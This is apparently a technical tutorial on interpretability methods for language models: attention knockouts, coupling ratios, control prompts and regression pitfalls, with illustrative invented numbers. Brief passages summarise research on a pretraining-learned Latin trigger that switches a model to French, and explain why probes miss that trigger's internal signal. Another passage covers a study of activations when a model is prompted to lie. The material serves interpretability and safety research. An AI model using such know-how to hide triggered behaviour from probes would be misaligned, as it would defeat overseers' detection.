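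To test for it, the experimenter varies which tokens are unable to attend to the clause, and in which layers. Invented results for Anna's prompt might look like this:

| Tokens that cannot attend to the clause | Layers | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 |
| Last token only | All | 2.7 |
| Every later token | All | −0.8 |
| Every later token | Upper half | 2.8 |

The third row shows that the clause matters a great deal, although the second row alone would suggest that it barely matters. Together, they show that the tokens in between can pass on most of the clause's influence when the last token can't attend to it directly. From the fourth row, we can infer that the later tokens have received the information they need by halfway up the network. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking every later token from attending to the clause in every layer stops any information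 from leaving it. This version therefore tests whether the text matters, and the narrower knockouts help to trace how its influence moves through the network.

Experiments suggest that leakage is common and can happen early. Garg and Beck ran a corrupted prompt through a model and restored the activations at some positions to their clean-prompt values. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect on the answer as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and restoring the corrupted positions did almost nothing. The effect had moved to other tokens, and in the late layers nearly all of it was at the final position. The same shift appeared in the chat models, at depths that varied with the task.

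Published knockouts differ in which connections between tokens they block. Endy and colleagues cut the connection from one token to one other token, and contrast this with earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who blocked a token from all later ones. *Attention Consistency* makes tokens invisible for "subsequent generation steps". If such a mask starts only when the model begins to write, later prompt tokens may already carry information from the masked ones.

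The number of layers to block is also a compromise. If only one layer is blocked, the model may pick up the same information one layer later, so most studies block a window of several neighbouring layers. But a wide window can do general damage. Endy and colleagues blocked nine layers, which is 37.5% of the depth of their smallest models, and this damaged those models much more than the larger ones. They recommend narrower windows for small models.

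### Why later text cannot change earlier activations

A left-to-right model permanently knocks out attention from each position to later ones, so two prompts have identical activations before the first token that differs. For every position i, the mask term is −∞ for all positions after i, so the first layer's output at i depends only on the tokens up to i. The second layer's output at i is computed from the first layer's outputs at those same positions, so it also depends only on those tokens, and the same holds for every later layer.

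When comparing two prompts, it is easy to overlook that a token's representation cannot depend on text that comes after it. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models descriptions of 60 patients, with or without multiple-choice instructions after them, to test whether the format changed how the models represented the case. A probe for "needs emergency care" did about equally well on the description's tokens in both formats. Its scores differed by at most 0.009 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, those tokens can attend only leftwards, so the scores had to match and don't show whether the instructions had an effect.

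The instructions could affect only the tokens after the description. At the last token before the answer, the same kind of probe did worse in both formats. In the larger Gemma model, it scored about 0.84 with multiple choice and 0.80 without, compared with 0.99 on the description. To influence how the model processes the description, the instructions have to come before it, as they did in one follow-up experiment.

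The guarantee holds only if the code is correct. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that a faulty implementation can let later text affect earlier positions, and that the fault may go unnoticed because it makes training and test scores look better. A useful check is to run the same prompt with two different endings and confirm that the activations before the ending match, apart from rounding. Models such as BERT offer no such guarantee because they attend in both directions, so a clause can also affect the representations of the tokens before it.

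### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Attention knockout became well known through a study of how models recall facts, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, within a window of nine of GPT-2's 48 layers or five of GPT-J's 28. By moving the window through the network, they found where blocking attention to each group of words harmed the prediction most.

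Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues inferred that the last token of the prompt first takes in the relation (here, ownership) and later takes the answer from the subject. Other measurements supported this by showing that, by the upper layers, the activations at the subject's last token pointed to many related words, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for Iron Man.

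These knockouts blocked only the last token, so information could still have reached it through other tokens. A null result is therefore weak evidence, but the large drops still show that the last token gets much of what it needs directly from the subject.

Endy and colleagues repeated the test on 672 facts with GPT-2 and several Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. Blocking the subject in the later-middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer in all of them. In the original Mamba design, however, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised that probability to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues don't explain this result. The intervention probably put the model into a state that it never reaches in normal use, since it seems unlikely that the model encoded every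 answer almost perfectly and that this connection was suppressing them. This is a reason not to treat the size of a knockout effect as a direct measure of how much information the model was using.

### Where Laya reads the names of its options

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) reports a much more thorough set of knockouts on Laya, a model that uses bidirectional attention and answers multiple-choice questions about a text in a single pass. Each option has a marker token followed by a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model produces the option's score at that marker.

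Laya often chooses an option by its name, even though the description is supposed to decide the answer. Khan and colleagues showed this by moving each name onto the next option's description, so the label "billing" might precede a description of technical faults. The correct answer to a complaint about an invoice was still the option that described invoices, whatever its name. On 320 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the familiar name 66.9% of the time.

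They then looked for the point where the name enters the decision. Their ten knockout specifications each name the tokens that receive information, the tokens they cannot attend to, and whether the two must belong to the same option. They applied them in windows of four neighbouring layers, moving up two layers at a time through the network's 28, and also in all layers at once. The main results were:

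| Blocked connection | Layers (numbered from 0) | Model follows the name |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9% |
| Marker reading its own name | 12–15 | 56.6% |
| Marker reading its own name | 14–17 | 16.2% |
| Marker reading its own name | 16–19 | 15.0% |
| Marker reading its own name | 18–21 | 51.6% |
| Marker reading its own name | All | 3.8% |
| Marker reading its own description | 14–17 | 86.2% |
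| Marker reading the question | 14–17 | 66.6% |
| Marker reading the other options | 14–17 | 66.9% |
| Description reading its own name | All | 71.6% |

The marker reads the name in the middle layers. Blocking earlier windows had little effect because the marker could still read the name afterwards, and blocking later ones had less effect because the marker had already read it. Khan and colleagues confirmed this by restoring the name tokens' activations to their values from the unswapped prompt. On the questions they used for tuning, this recovered 90% of the correct option's lead at layer 15, 17% at layer 20 and none at layer 24. An experimenter who blocked only the last few layers could easily have concluded that the name was unimportant.

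Before running anything, the researchers predicted that the marker would take in information from the name in the first third of the network. Blocking this in the first eight layers changed the rate by at most 0.6 points, so testing every window of layers is safer than guessing. The attention weights were a fair guide to which layers mattered, but how strongly an individual head attended to the name had no correlation with the effect of removing that head, so the weights don't replace these tests.

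The other connections act as controls. Blocking the question or the other options in the same layers hardly changed anything, so interfering with these layers does not by itself explain the large effect. The last row tests whether the description tokens copy the name and pass it on. If they did, stopping them from reading the name should have lowered the rate, but it did not. The row for all layers gives stronger evidence that no other route carries much of the effect. When the marker could not read its own name in any layer, the model followed the name only 3.8% of the time.

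Khan and colleagues' knockouts could have missed the name's influence if they had used only ordinary questions, in which the names were on the right descriptions. On those questions, accuracy was 90.3% without a knockout, 90.6% with the name blocked in every layer, and 88.4% with the description blocked in every layer. Neither seems to matter here because either is enough to find the answer. The name's influence showed up only when the two conflicted or when the description was missing. On the full set of 951 questions with the descriptions deleted, blocking the name in layers 14–17 cut accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%.

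A version of Laya trained on misplaced names followed the name on only 11.2% of the swapped questions. When Khan and colleagues blocked its access to the descriptions in layers 14–17, the rate rose to 55.9%. The model was still using the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. These results come from one model design and synthetic questions, so the same layers may not matter in other models.

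### Which representation carries the effect

Masking can't separate the chain from the fork, because masking Anna's clause lowers both r and y under either arrangement.

The same gap remains in the Laya experiments, even though the knockouts narrowed the route to a few layers. A probe could identify an option's name from the marker's activations with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0, long before the layers where blocking made a difference. So the marker carries information about the name early, but the decision doesn't seem to depend on it at that stage. In layers 14–19, the marker could be picking up the word itself, its meaning, or a judgement that it fits the text. Khan and colleagues tried to find out by deleting from the marker's activations one direction that a probe had linked to the correct name. The model's choices did not change, but the edit was too weak to be informative. It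 moved the score difference between the competing options by 0.11 on average, less than the 0.20 from deleting a random direction, and both shifts were tiny compared with the difference's standard deviation of 18.

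## Measuring how strongly a representation and an output depend on the span

Masking Anna's clause changes both r and y, but r comes from a probe and y is a difference between logits, so the two changes are in different units. To compare them, we can express each change as a share of the gap between the two prompts in the minimal pair. This share is the source coupling. The term has no agreed formula, and several papers use "coupling" for something else, but a simple definition is:

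representation coupling = [r(x) − r(x with S masked)] / [r(x) − r(x′)]

output coupling = [y(x) − y(x with S masked)] / [y(x) − y(x′)]

A coupling of 0 means that masking changed nothing. A coupling of 1 means that masking moved the score all the way to its value in the partner prompt. Suppose a second model, with a probe that gives a probability, produces these invented scores:

| Run | r | y |
|---|---|---|
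| "allergic" prompt | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| "partial" prompt | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| "allergic" prompt, clause masked | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The representation coupling is (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875. The output coupling is (2.0 − 0.2) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.60.

Patching studies use the same arithmetic. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examine a model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. They replace one component's activation with its value from a run in which noise has overwritten the phrase, and calculate how much of the preference for French disappears, as a percentage of the gap between the two runs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar score, called necessity, on a reversed scale. A score near 1 means the model behaves as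 if nothing had changed, and a low score means the component is necessary. One minus this score has the same form as a coupling.

### What a coupling of 0.60 means

The clause is the only difference between the two prompts, so it accounts for the entire gap of 3.0. The 0.60 is where the model's answer falls when the prompt contains nothing about Anna and nuts, not the share of the answer that the clause accounts for. That position is slightly closer to the "partial" answer than to the "allergic" one.

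This is easier to see if we also delete the clause from the "partial" prompt. The two prompts then contain the same text, so y is again 0.2, and the output coupling of the "partial" prompt is (−1.0 − 0.2) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.40. The two couplings add up to 1, as they would in any model. Arora and colleagues added a reversed copy of every pair to their data, which is sensible for patching, but averaging the coupling over such a dataset would give exactly 0.5 for any model.

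The sum is more useful when the mask is incomplete, as with a knockout that blocks only the last token:

coupling of x + coupling of x′ = 1 − [y(x masked) − y(x′ masked)] / [y(x) − y(x′)]

If the two prompts still differ by 0.6 in y after masking, the couplings add up to 0.8, and a fifth of the original gap remains.

### Reading the two couplings together

If y depended only on r and the relation were linear, the two couplings would be equal. The line through the two untouched prompts predicts y = −0.625 when r is 0.2, but the masked prompt gave y = 0.2. Either something other than r is keeping y higher, or the relation is curved. Curvature is likely because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. Converting the probe's probabilities to log-odds lowers the representation coupling from 0.875 to about 0.82, which accounts for some but not most of the discrepancy.

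There is no natural cut-off between high and low coupling, but the extreme cases are fairly easy to interpret:

| Representation coupling | Output coupling | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The clause affects both, in a chain, a fork or a mixture |
| High | Low | The model doesn't use this representation, or it has another reason to give the same answer |
| Low | High | The clause affects the answer by a route that this probe doesn't read |
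| Low | Low | The rest of the prompt supplies the same information, or the mask leaks |

High representation coupling with low output coupling doesn't show that the representation is unused. The model might answer "no" with or without the clause because it predicts that anyone would turn down the cake. It might also have more than one way to reach the answer, as Laya did on ordinary questions, where either an option's name or its description was enough. When both couplings are low, the surrounding text is the first thing to check. If the prompt also includes a sentence about Anna reading the label for traces of almonds, the model can infer the allergy without the clause.

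Kulumba and colleagues found that a probe can miss a signal that changes the output. Their model, Gaperon-8B, learned during pretraining to switch to French after a Latin trigger, which works 98.9% of the time. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French text from English. On ordinary French, the probes assigned French a high probability at every layer. On English text followed by the trigger, that probability was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, then rose to about 1 at the last. Corrupting the final position at any layer stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was present throughout, though the corruption also harmed the model's other abilities.

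Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the direction for natural French. The evidence for this is weaker, since they also found that the natural French direction was poorly defined in many of those layers. They do show that a probe for French would miss the trigger there. The coupling formula wouldn't help either, because the probe gives nearly the same low score to the working trigger and to a version with its tokens scrambled, so the denominator of the representation coupling is close to zero.

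### Small denominators and scores above 1

When the two prompts barely differ, a tiny change from masking can produce an enormous share. Here are three invented pairs:

| Gap, y(x) − y(x′) | Change on masking, y(x) − y(x masked) | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The average coupling is 2.07, which isn't representative of any pair. Peng and Nuchged had this problem in one of their comparisons. They note that the two larger ratios come from conditions with a small denominator.

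One solution is to drop such pairs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this in a patching experiment, and 229 of 256 pairs remain on one task. The result then applies only to pairs with a clear gap. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, keeps all the pairs and reports each share as the slope of a line through the origin:

share = Σ (gap × change) / Σ gap²

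This is the same as averaging the individual shares, each weighted by its squared gap. For the three pairs above, it gives 0.603. The third pair hardly affects the result, but the same weighting means a few pairs with very large gaps can dominate it, so plotting the changes against the gaps is also useful.

Statisticians know these problems from the "proportion mediated", the share of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. *manymome*, which describes a software package for such analyses, gives the formula as ab / (ab + c′), where ab is the indirect effect and c′ is the direct effect. If the indirect effect is 3, the proportion is 1.5 when the direct effect is −1 and 30 when it is −2.9. The package calculates the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign.

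*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that the proportion mediated is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, yet 21 of the papers it reviewed reported it from samples that small. It also notes that a large share of a trivial effect is still trivial. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found implausible proportions in simulations with no true total effect. For coupling, this means confirming that the gap is real before dividing by it, and also reporting the change in its original units.

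A coupling above 1 isn't necessarily an error. If y fell to −1.6 when we masked Anna's clause, the output coupling would be 3.6 / 3.0 = 1.2, so the model would favour "yes" more with no clause than with "partial to nuts". The "partial" clause may raise the chance of "no", perhaps because it mentions nuts near an offer of food. Or the mask may have damaged the model, as zeros did in Kshirsagar's chess experiments.

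Inside the network, shares above 1 often mean that components have opposing effects. Armstrong found that in some small models, ten attention heads accounted for 1.06 to 1.44 times the total effect. Knocking out these heads reversed the effect instead of reducing it to zero, so the remaining heads must have had the opposite effect. A negative coupling means that masking moved the score away from the partner prompt, which can also result from opposing influences.

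### Two high couplings still fit a fork

Suppose both couplings are high, and that we now repeat the experiment with clauses of different strengths. These numbers are also invented:

| Clause | Fall in r on masking | Fall in y on masking |
|---|---|---|
| "who is not fond of nuts" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "who avoids nuts" | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| "who is allergic to nuts" | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| "who nearly died after eating a nut" | 0.8 | 2.1 |

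The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99. Like the scores from untouched prompts, this is consistent with both a fork and a chain, because the stronger clauses also contain more alarming words, which might affect the answer directly. Testing more clauses would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but wouldn't help choose between these explanations.

Variation unrelated to the clause is slightly more informative. If r is unusually high for one dish, y should be unusually high too in a chain, but not necessarily in a simple fork. However, something earlier in the network could raise both, so this leftover correlation isn't decisive. It is also possible that r and y are almost the same measurement. By the last few layers, a probe trained to detect "cannot eat nuts" may only detect that the model is about to write "no".

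*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a case that looks like a fork. The paper tests whether a cue in the prompt affects models' explanations of their own answers through a particular component of the activations. The cue's identity was easy to recover from the activations, with an R² of 0.91 on one set of prompts and 0.94 on another. But setting the component to its value under a different cue had less than 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue in the text, and the effect wasn't reliably larger than that of a control direction. The model might still use the cue in another form, but this component can't be carrying much of the cue's influence. Detecting this required changing the activations as well as the text.

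### How one answer affects the next

Armstrong's study is a good example of what an intervention adds to a measure of coupling. It asks how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the model might be asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserts either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, so the two conversations differ in exactly one token, and measures the log-odds ℓ of "Yes" on the second question:

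κ = ℓ(second question | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second question | first answer "No")

κ, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is the gap between the two members of a minimal pair and the denominator in the formulas above. Armstrong gets the shares later by editing the activations and measuring how much of κ remains. The study covers 3,600 pairs of questions on 120 topics, in 22 models with about 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

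To find the representation, Armstrong subtracts the activations at an inserted "No" from those at an inserted "Yes" and averages the difference over many questions. This gives one direction g at each layer. The ablation then replaces the component of each activation vector h along g with its average value m on ordinary text:

h(edited) = h − [(h·g) − m] g

Armstrong ablated the direction at every token position, across the band of layers where later tokens pick up the first answer. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, this left between −0.03 and 0.15 of the coupling, compared with 0.75 to 1.06 after ablating a random direction in the same layers. The first answer's effect on the second therefore depends heavily on this direction, and the result is hard to explain as general damage from editing those layers. Source coupling alone could not have shown this, because masking the first answer would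 have removed all of that answer's effects on the network's activations, whether or not they influenced the second answer.

Two further runs check that the scale is right. Replacing the embedding of "No" with that of "Yes" should reproduce the whole effect, and it gave a share between 0.996 and 1.011. Removing the difference between the two answers at every layer should eliminate the effect, and the remaining share was between −0.003 and 0.004. Source coupling can be checked just as easily, since an empty mask should give exactly 0 and replacing the clause with its partner should give exactly 1.

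The effect of an ablation depends heavily on where it is applied. When Armstrong removed g only at the first answer's token, at one layer, between 0.16 and 0.88 of the coupling remained, because some of the information in g had already reached later tokens. The same leakage makes narrow knockouts misleading.

The direction also carries more than a record of the first answer. Even when the ablation left the prompt's first token alone, Qwen3-1.7B kept the same answer to only 60% of standalone questions, and Qwen3-4B to only 66%. Armstrong concludes that g is partly a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". A constant shift towards one answer would cancel out in κ, so it doesn't explain why the coupling disappeared, but in these two models the edit clearly affected more than the concept of interest.

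The study also gives a reason not to dismiss a representation just because its changes correlate poorly with changes in the output. How far a first answer moved the activations along g barely predicted the size of κ, with rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.29. Armstrong also measured the second question's sensitivity by pushing the activations along g by a fixed amount and recording the change in the second answer. This sensitivity predicted κ much better, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.95 in 19 of 20 models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer pulled the second in the same direction for 12% of pairs when the model played a survey respondent and for 81% when it played a helpful assistant.

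Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each prompt states the colours of two people (for example, Lina is red and Niko is blue) and asks about one of them. The same edit, at the same size, had opposite effects on the choice between answers in two prompt formats with different answer words. Averaging over both formats could cancel these effects and make the representation seem irrelevant, so it is better to calculate coupling for each format before combining the results.

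### Matching effects on behaviour and self-explanation

Researchers can also intervene at many places in the network and check whether two outputs change together. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". The training explanations described the model's behaviour before training, but that behaviour then drifted. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The coupling appeared only when they also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers.

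They wanted to know whether the model produces its answers and its explanations from the same internal states. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the answer to one question but not the other. They then copied activations from one prompt to the other, one layer and token at a time, and calculated a normalised logit difference:

NLD = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

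This measure has the same form as source coupling but uses a patch instead of a mask. Its values for the answer and for the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 across all the patched positions. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

This is stronger evidence than two correlated couplings, because each point comes from changing the activations while keeping the text the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same activations for the answer and the explanation. That is reasonable at the level of positions, but each position carries many representations and a patch copies all of them, so the answer and the explanation could still depend on different representations within the same activation vector.

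To explain a hint's effect correctly, the model also needs information about what it would answer without the hint, so Guo and colleagues ran a second test that repeated the comparison using the answer to the prompt without the hint. The two effects were correlated when the researchers patched from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, but not in the reverse direction. This setup was noisier because the patched tokens no longer matched between prompts, and the effects were about half as large. The evidence that the two outputs share internal states is therefore much weaker for the answer the model would have given without the hint than for the answer it gives with the hint.

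In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) uses "lagged" to mean a delay during training. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia model at eight stages of training. A probe could read the target property almost perfectly from the first stage onwards, but in 43 of the 48 combinations, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer. Xun also divides the push's effect by the size of the representation along that direction, and the result never exceeds 0.11%. This percentage is hard to interpret because it divides logits by activation units, so it isn't a share of anything. The push also had a fixed length while the representation grew up to 57-fold, which would shrink the ratio even if the model's sensitivity stayed the same. Xun's tests with stronger pushes are more persuasive, because within the range tested these also had no detectable effect in those 43 cases.

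### Correlations created by subtraction

Coupling scores are differences, and subtracting the same number from two quantities can make them correlated even when they are otherwise unrelated. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, ran into this problem while studying how telling a model that it loves a certain number changes which animal it names as its favourite. Velmurugan ran two prompts with different numbers, copied the activations at the last token from one (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and measured whether the animal scores then followed the donor or the recipient.

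The first version of the analysis relied on subtraction. Velmurugan checked it by shuffling the donors, so that each result was paired with a donor that had played no part in it. A sound measure should then show no effect, but this one still showed one because the donor and outcome measures both contained the recipient's score.

A simplified version of such an analysis makes the error clear. Let D, R and P be the animal scores from the donor, recipient and patched runs. We might subtract the recipient's score from both of the others, and find the slope of P − R against D − R. Suppose the patch works perfectly, so that P = D. The slope is 1, as it should be. Now replace D on the horizontal axis with an unrelated donor's score, D*. If all the scores are independent and equally variable, then:

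slope = Cov(D − R, D* − R) / Var(D* − R) = Var(R) / [Var(D*) + Var(R)] = 0.5

An unrelated donor appears to have half the control, purely because R is on both sides. Velmurugan replaced the subtraction with a regression that gives the recipient a term of its own:

P = α + β·D + γ·R + error

Here β measures how closely the result follows the donor when the recipient's score is held constant. With shuffled donors, β was near zero at every depth. With the real donors, halfway through the network, β was 0.04 and γ was 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B, while in the 70B version β was 0.77 and γ was 0.19. The larger model's answer was already following the donor by that point, while the smaller model's was still following the recipient. Velmurugan changed the formula before collecting any data from the 70B model, so that result can't have influenced the choice of formula.

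The same mistake is common in other fields. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level...*, show it with 50 pairs of random numbers standing for people's performance before and after brain stimulation. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only −0.04, but the correlation between the first score and the change was −0.67, which looks like strong evidence that stimulation helps poor performers and harms good ones. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* derives the general formula for the correlation between baseline and change, which gives −0.71 for unrelated scores with equal variance. It recommends adjusting for the baseline by regression.

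Coupling could easily lead to a false claim that the model relies more on the clause when it answers "no" more strongly. Testing this by correlating y(x) with y(x) − y(x masked) puts y(x) on both sides, so the correlation would be about +0.71 even if the masked scores were unrelated to the original ones.

The slope version of coupling has a related weakness, because both the gap and the change on masking contain y(x). If the clause has no effect and the three runs differ only by small, independent amounts due to quirks of wording, the slope will still be about 0.5, which could be mistaken for real coupling. Armstrong's ablation shares avoid this problem because the edited and unedited values of κ come from separate runs. For source coupling, one check is to word each prompt in two ways and correlate the gaps from one wording with the changes on masking from the other. If the clause has no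 effect and the quirks of the two wordings are independent, the correlation should be close to zero.

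## Choosing the control clause

The output coupling of 0.60 comes from replacing Anna's clause with one particular mask. A different replacement can give a very different figure, so the experimenter has to choose the control clause with a specific rival explanation in mind.

The model in the coupling example gave y = 2.0 for "allergic to nuts" and −1.0 for "partial to nuts". Here are five control clauses that could go in the same place, each five words long. The scores are again invented.

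| Control clause | Kind | y | Fall from 2.0 | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "who is partial to nuts" | Opposite meaning | −1.0 | 3.0 | The model says "no" whatever the clause says |
| "who is dressed in red" | Unrelated, same length | −0.4 | 2.4 | Any clause of this length leads to "no" |
| "who is selling the nuts" | Same topic without the property | 1.4 | 0.6 | Any mention of nuts leads to "no" |
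| "serving guests allergic to nuts" | Same words, another structure | 1.6 | 0.4 | The words "allergic to nuts" lead to "no", whoever has the allergy |
| "who cannot eat any nuts" | Paraphrase | 1.8 | 0.2 | The effect depends on this exact wording |

An experimenter who used only "dressed in red" as the control clause would see the score fall by 2.4 and the answer switch to "yes", and would conclude that the answer depends on the allergy. One who used only "selling the nuts" would see the score fall by 0.6 and the answer stay the same, and would conclude that the answer mostly doesn't depend on the allergy. Dividing each fall by the 3.0 gap in the minimal pair gives output couplings of 0.8 and 0.2. Both measurements are correct, but they differ because the experimenters compared the allergy clause with different controls.

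### What each difference means

The fall of 2.4 is the effect of this clause compared with an irrelevant one. It combines the effects of the allergy, the mention of nuts just before an offer of almond cake, and the medical word "allergic". The fall of 0.6 is the effect of the allergy when both prompts mention nuts, which is closer to what people usually want to know, but a single control clause is weak evidence for it. Someone selling nuts may be too busy for cake, which would keep y high and make the allergy look unimportant. Trying other clauses of the same kind, such as "who is painting some nuts", would show whether 1.4 is typical.

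The 0.6 also combines the fact that Anna can't eat nuts with the word "allergic". The last two controls help to separate them, because one has the word without the fact and the other has the fact without the word:

| | Without "allergic" | With "allergic" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing says that Anna can't eat nuts | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Anna can't eat nuts | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The fact adds 0.4 to the score in either column, and the word adds 0.2 in either row. Real scores rarely add up this neatly. If the fact added more in one column than in the other, its effect would depend on the wording, and the experimenter should report the effect in each column.

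The fall of 3.0 is the largest because "partial to nuts" does more than leave out the allergy. It also gives the model a reason to answer "yes". For any neutral clause n, we can split the difference into two parts:

y(allergic) − y(partial) = [y(allergic) − y(n)] + [y(n) − y(partial)]

With "dressed in red" as n, Anna's allergy accounts for 2.4 of the gap and her liking for nuts accounts for 0.6. With "selling the nuts" as n, the allergy accounts for only 0.6 and the liking for 2.4.

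Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate how strongly two events were connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, emails between a boss and a coworker increase sharply just before the narrator misses a promotion. In the control version, the promotion decision comes before the emails. Averaged over two stories, Qwen2.5-14B gave the ambiguous versions 4.58 and the controls 2.67, a difference of 1.91. If we take 4 as neutral, the ambiguous evidence raised the rating by only 0.58, while the evidence against a connection lowered it by 1.33.

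Patching has the same problem. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) warns that activations from a single donor prompt can carry a particular competing name, and that this name alone can change the model's prediction. The researchers instead replaced each attention head's output with that head's average output over a set of control prompts.

The opposite clause is still useful because it provides the large gap in y that patching and coupling need. But the choice of partner also determines what the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of counterfactual prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. A component that only copies the letter could matter a lot in one comparison and not at all in the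 other.

The five controls also apply to the representation. If a probe for "cannot eat nuts" gives nearly the same score to "allergic to nuts" and "selling the nuts", it is probably detecting any mention of nuts.

### Unrelated text of the same length

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* follows the usual rule for a control prompt, which is to change only the information of interest and keep the format and length the same. Breaking this rule can produce an effect unrelated to that information, because extra text sometimes changes a model's answers regardless of its content.

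*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that small models trained only on French seemed to gain 5 to 9 points on three English tasks when a block of French–English word equivalents preceded each question, as if they were using the translations. The experimenters then replaced the translations with unrelated statements or tautologies. With the answer template held constant, the translations raised scores by 2.33 points, the unrelated statements by 2.60 and the tautologies by 1.60. The translations themselves therefore added nothing detectable. Part of the original gain came from the answer template, which was French in the prompts with translations and English in those without.

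Matching the length can also shrink an effect without eliminating it. *Rift* (2026) measures how widely a model's activations spread over different directions, and finds a higher score when the prompt makes the model lie. The lie prompts were longer, and length alone raises the score. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens raised their score from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lie prompts. The lie prompt still scored higher for all 20 facts tested, but length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap. *Rift* attributes the rest to deception. The padding control doesn't establish this, because the study's natural lie prompts were also role-play instructions. An instruction to play an honest character would be a more informative comparison than padding.

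Mai and colleagues used a more realistic filler, a reminder to consider alternative explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty. Average ratings in the stories about suspicious events fell from 5.94 to 4.90 in Llama-8B and from 5.12 to 3.80 in Gemma-2-9B. To see what had changed inside the models, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label. Features associated with analysis became more active, and those associated with story details became less active.

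Any longer prompt or extra instruction might have had this effect. Mai and colleagues therefore wrote a placeholder reminder of about the same length that asked the model to read carefully, follow the rating scale and justify its rating. Both reminders affected features for sentence structure and instructions, but only the original one substantially increased the analytical features and reduced the story features. Length and generic instructions are therefore unlikely explanations.

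The first control clause doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary. The original reminder contains phrases such as "alternative explanations" and "weigh evidence", and the feature scores cover the whole prompt, including the reminder. Features that respond to analytical language would therefore become more active even if the model processed the story in the same way. A better test would add a second control that uses the same words in another role, such as a sentence about a colleague who always weighs the evidence, and would measure the features only at the story's tokens. The story would have to come after the reminder, because later text can't affect activations at earlier tokens in these models.

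Filler is hardest to write for a conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which studies how models come to adopt false claims, uses fixed acknowledgements and synthetic filler to keep conversations the same length, but notes that these don't reproduce natural dialogue. An effect measured against such filler may therefore come partly from the test conversation being more natural.

### The same topic or the same words

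"Larry stopped the car" suggests that he pressed the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests a less direct method, such as jumping in front of it. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested whether models distinguish the two. DeBERTa, a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, labelled all 188 pairs of sentences about direct and indirect causes "neutral".

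A linear probe could tell sentences like "The chef caused the butter to melt" from sentences like "The chef melted the butter" with 100% accuracy in layers 4 to 11. Butnaru and colleagues at first took this as a sign that the model represented the distinction but didn't use it. However, the sentences also differ in grammar, because only the first has an embedded clause. So they tested sentences with the same grammar as the first but a different meaning, such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt", and versions using "watched", "allowed" and "expected".

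| Layer | "Melted" against "caused to melt" | "Melted" against the control verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| 12 | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
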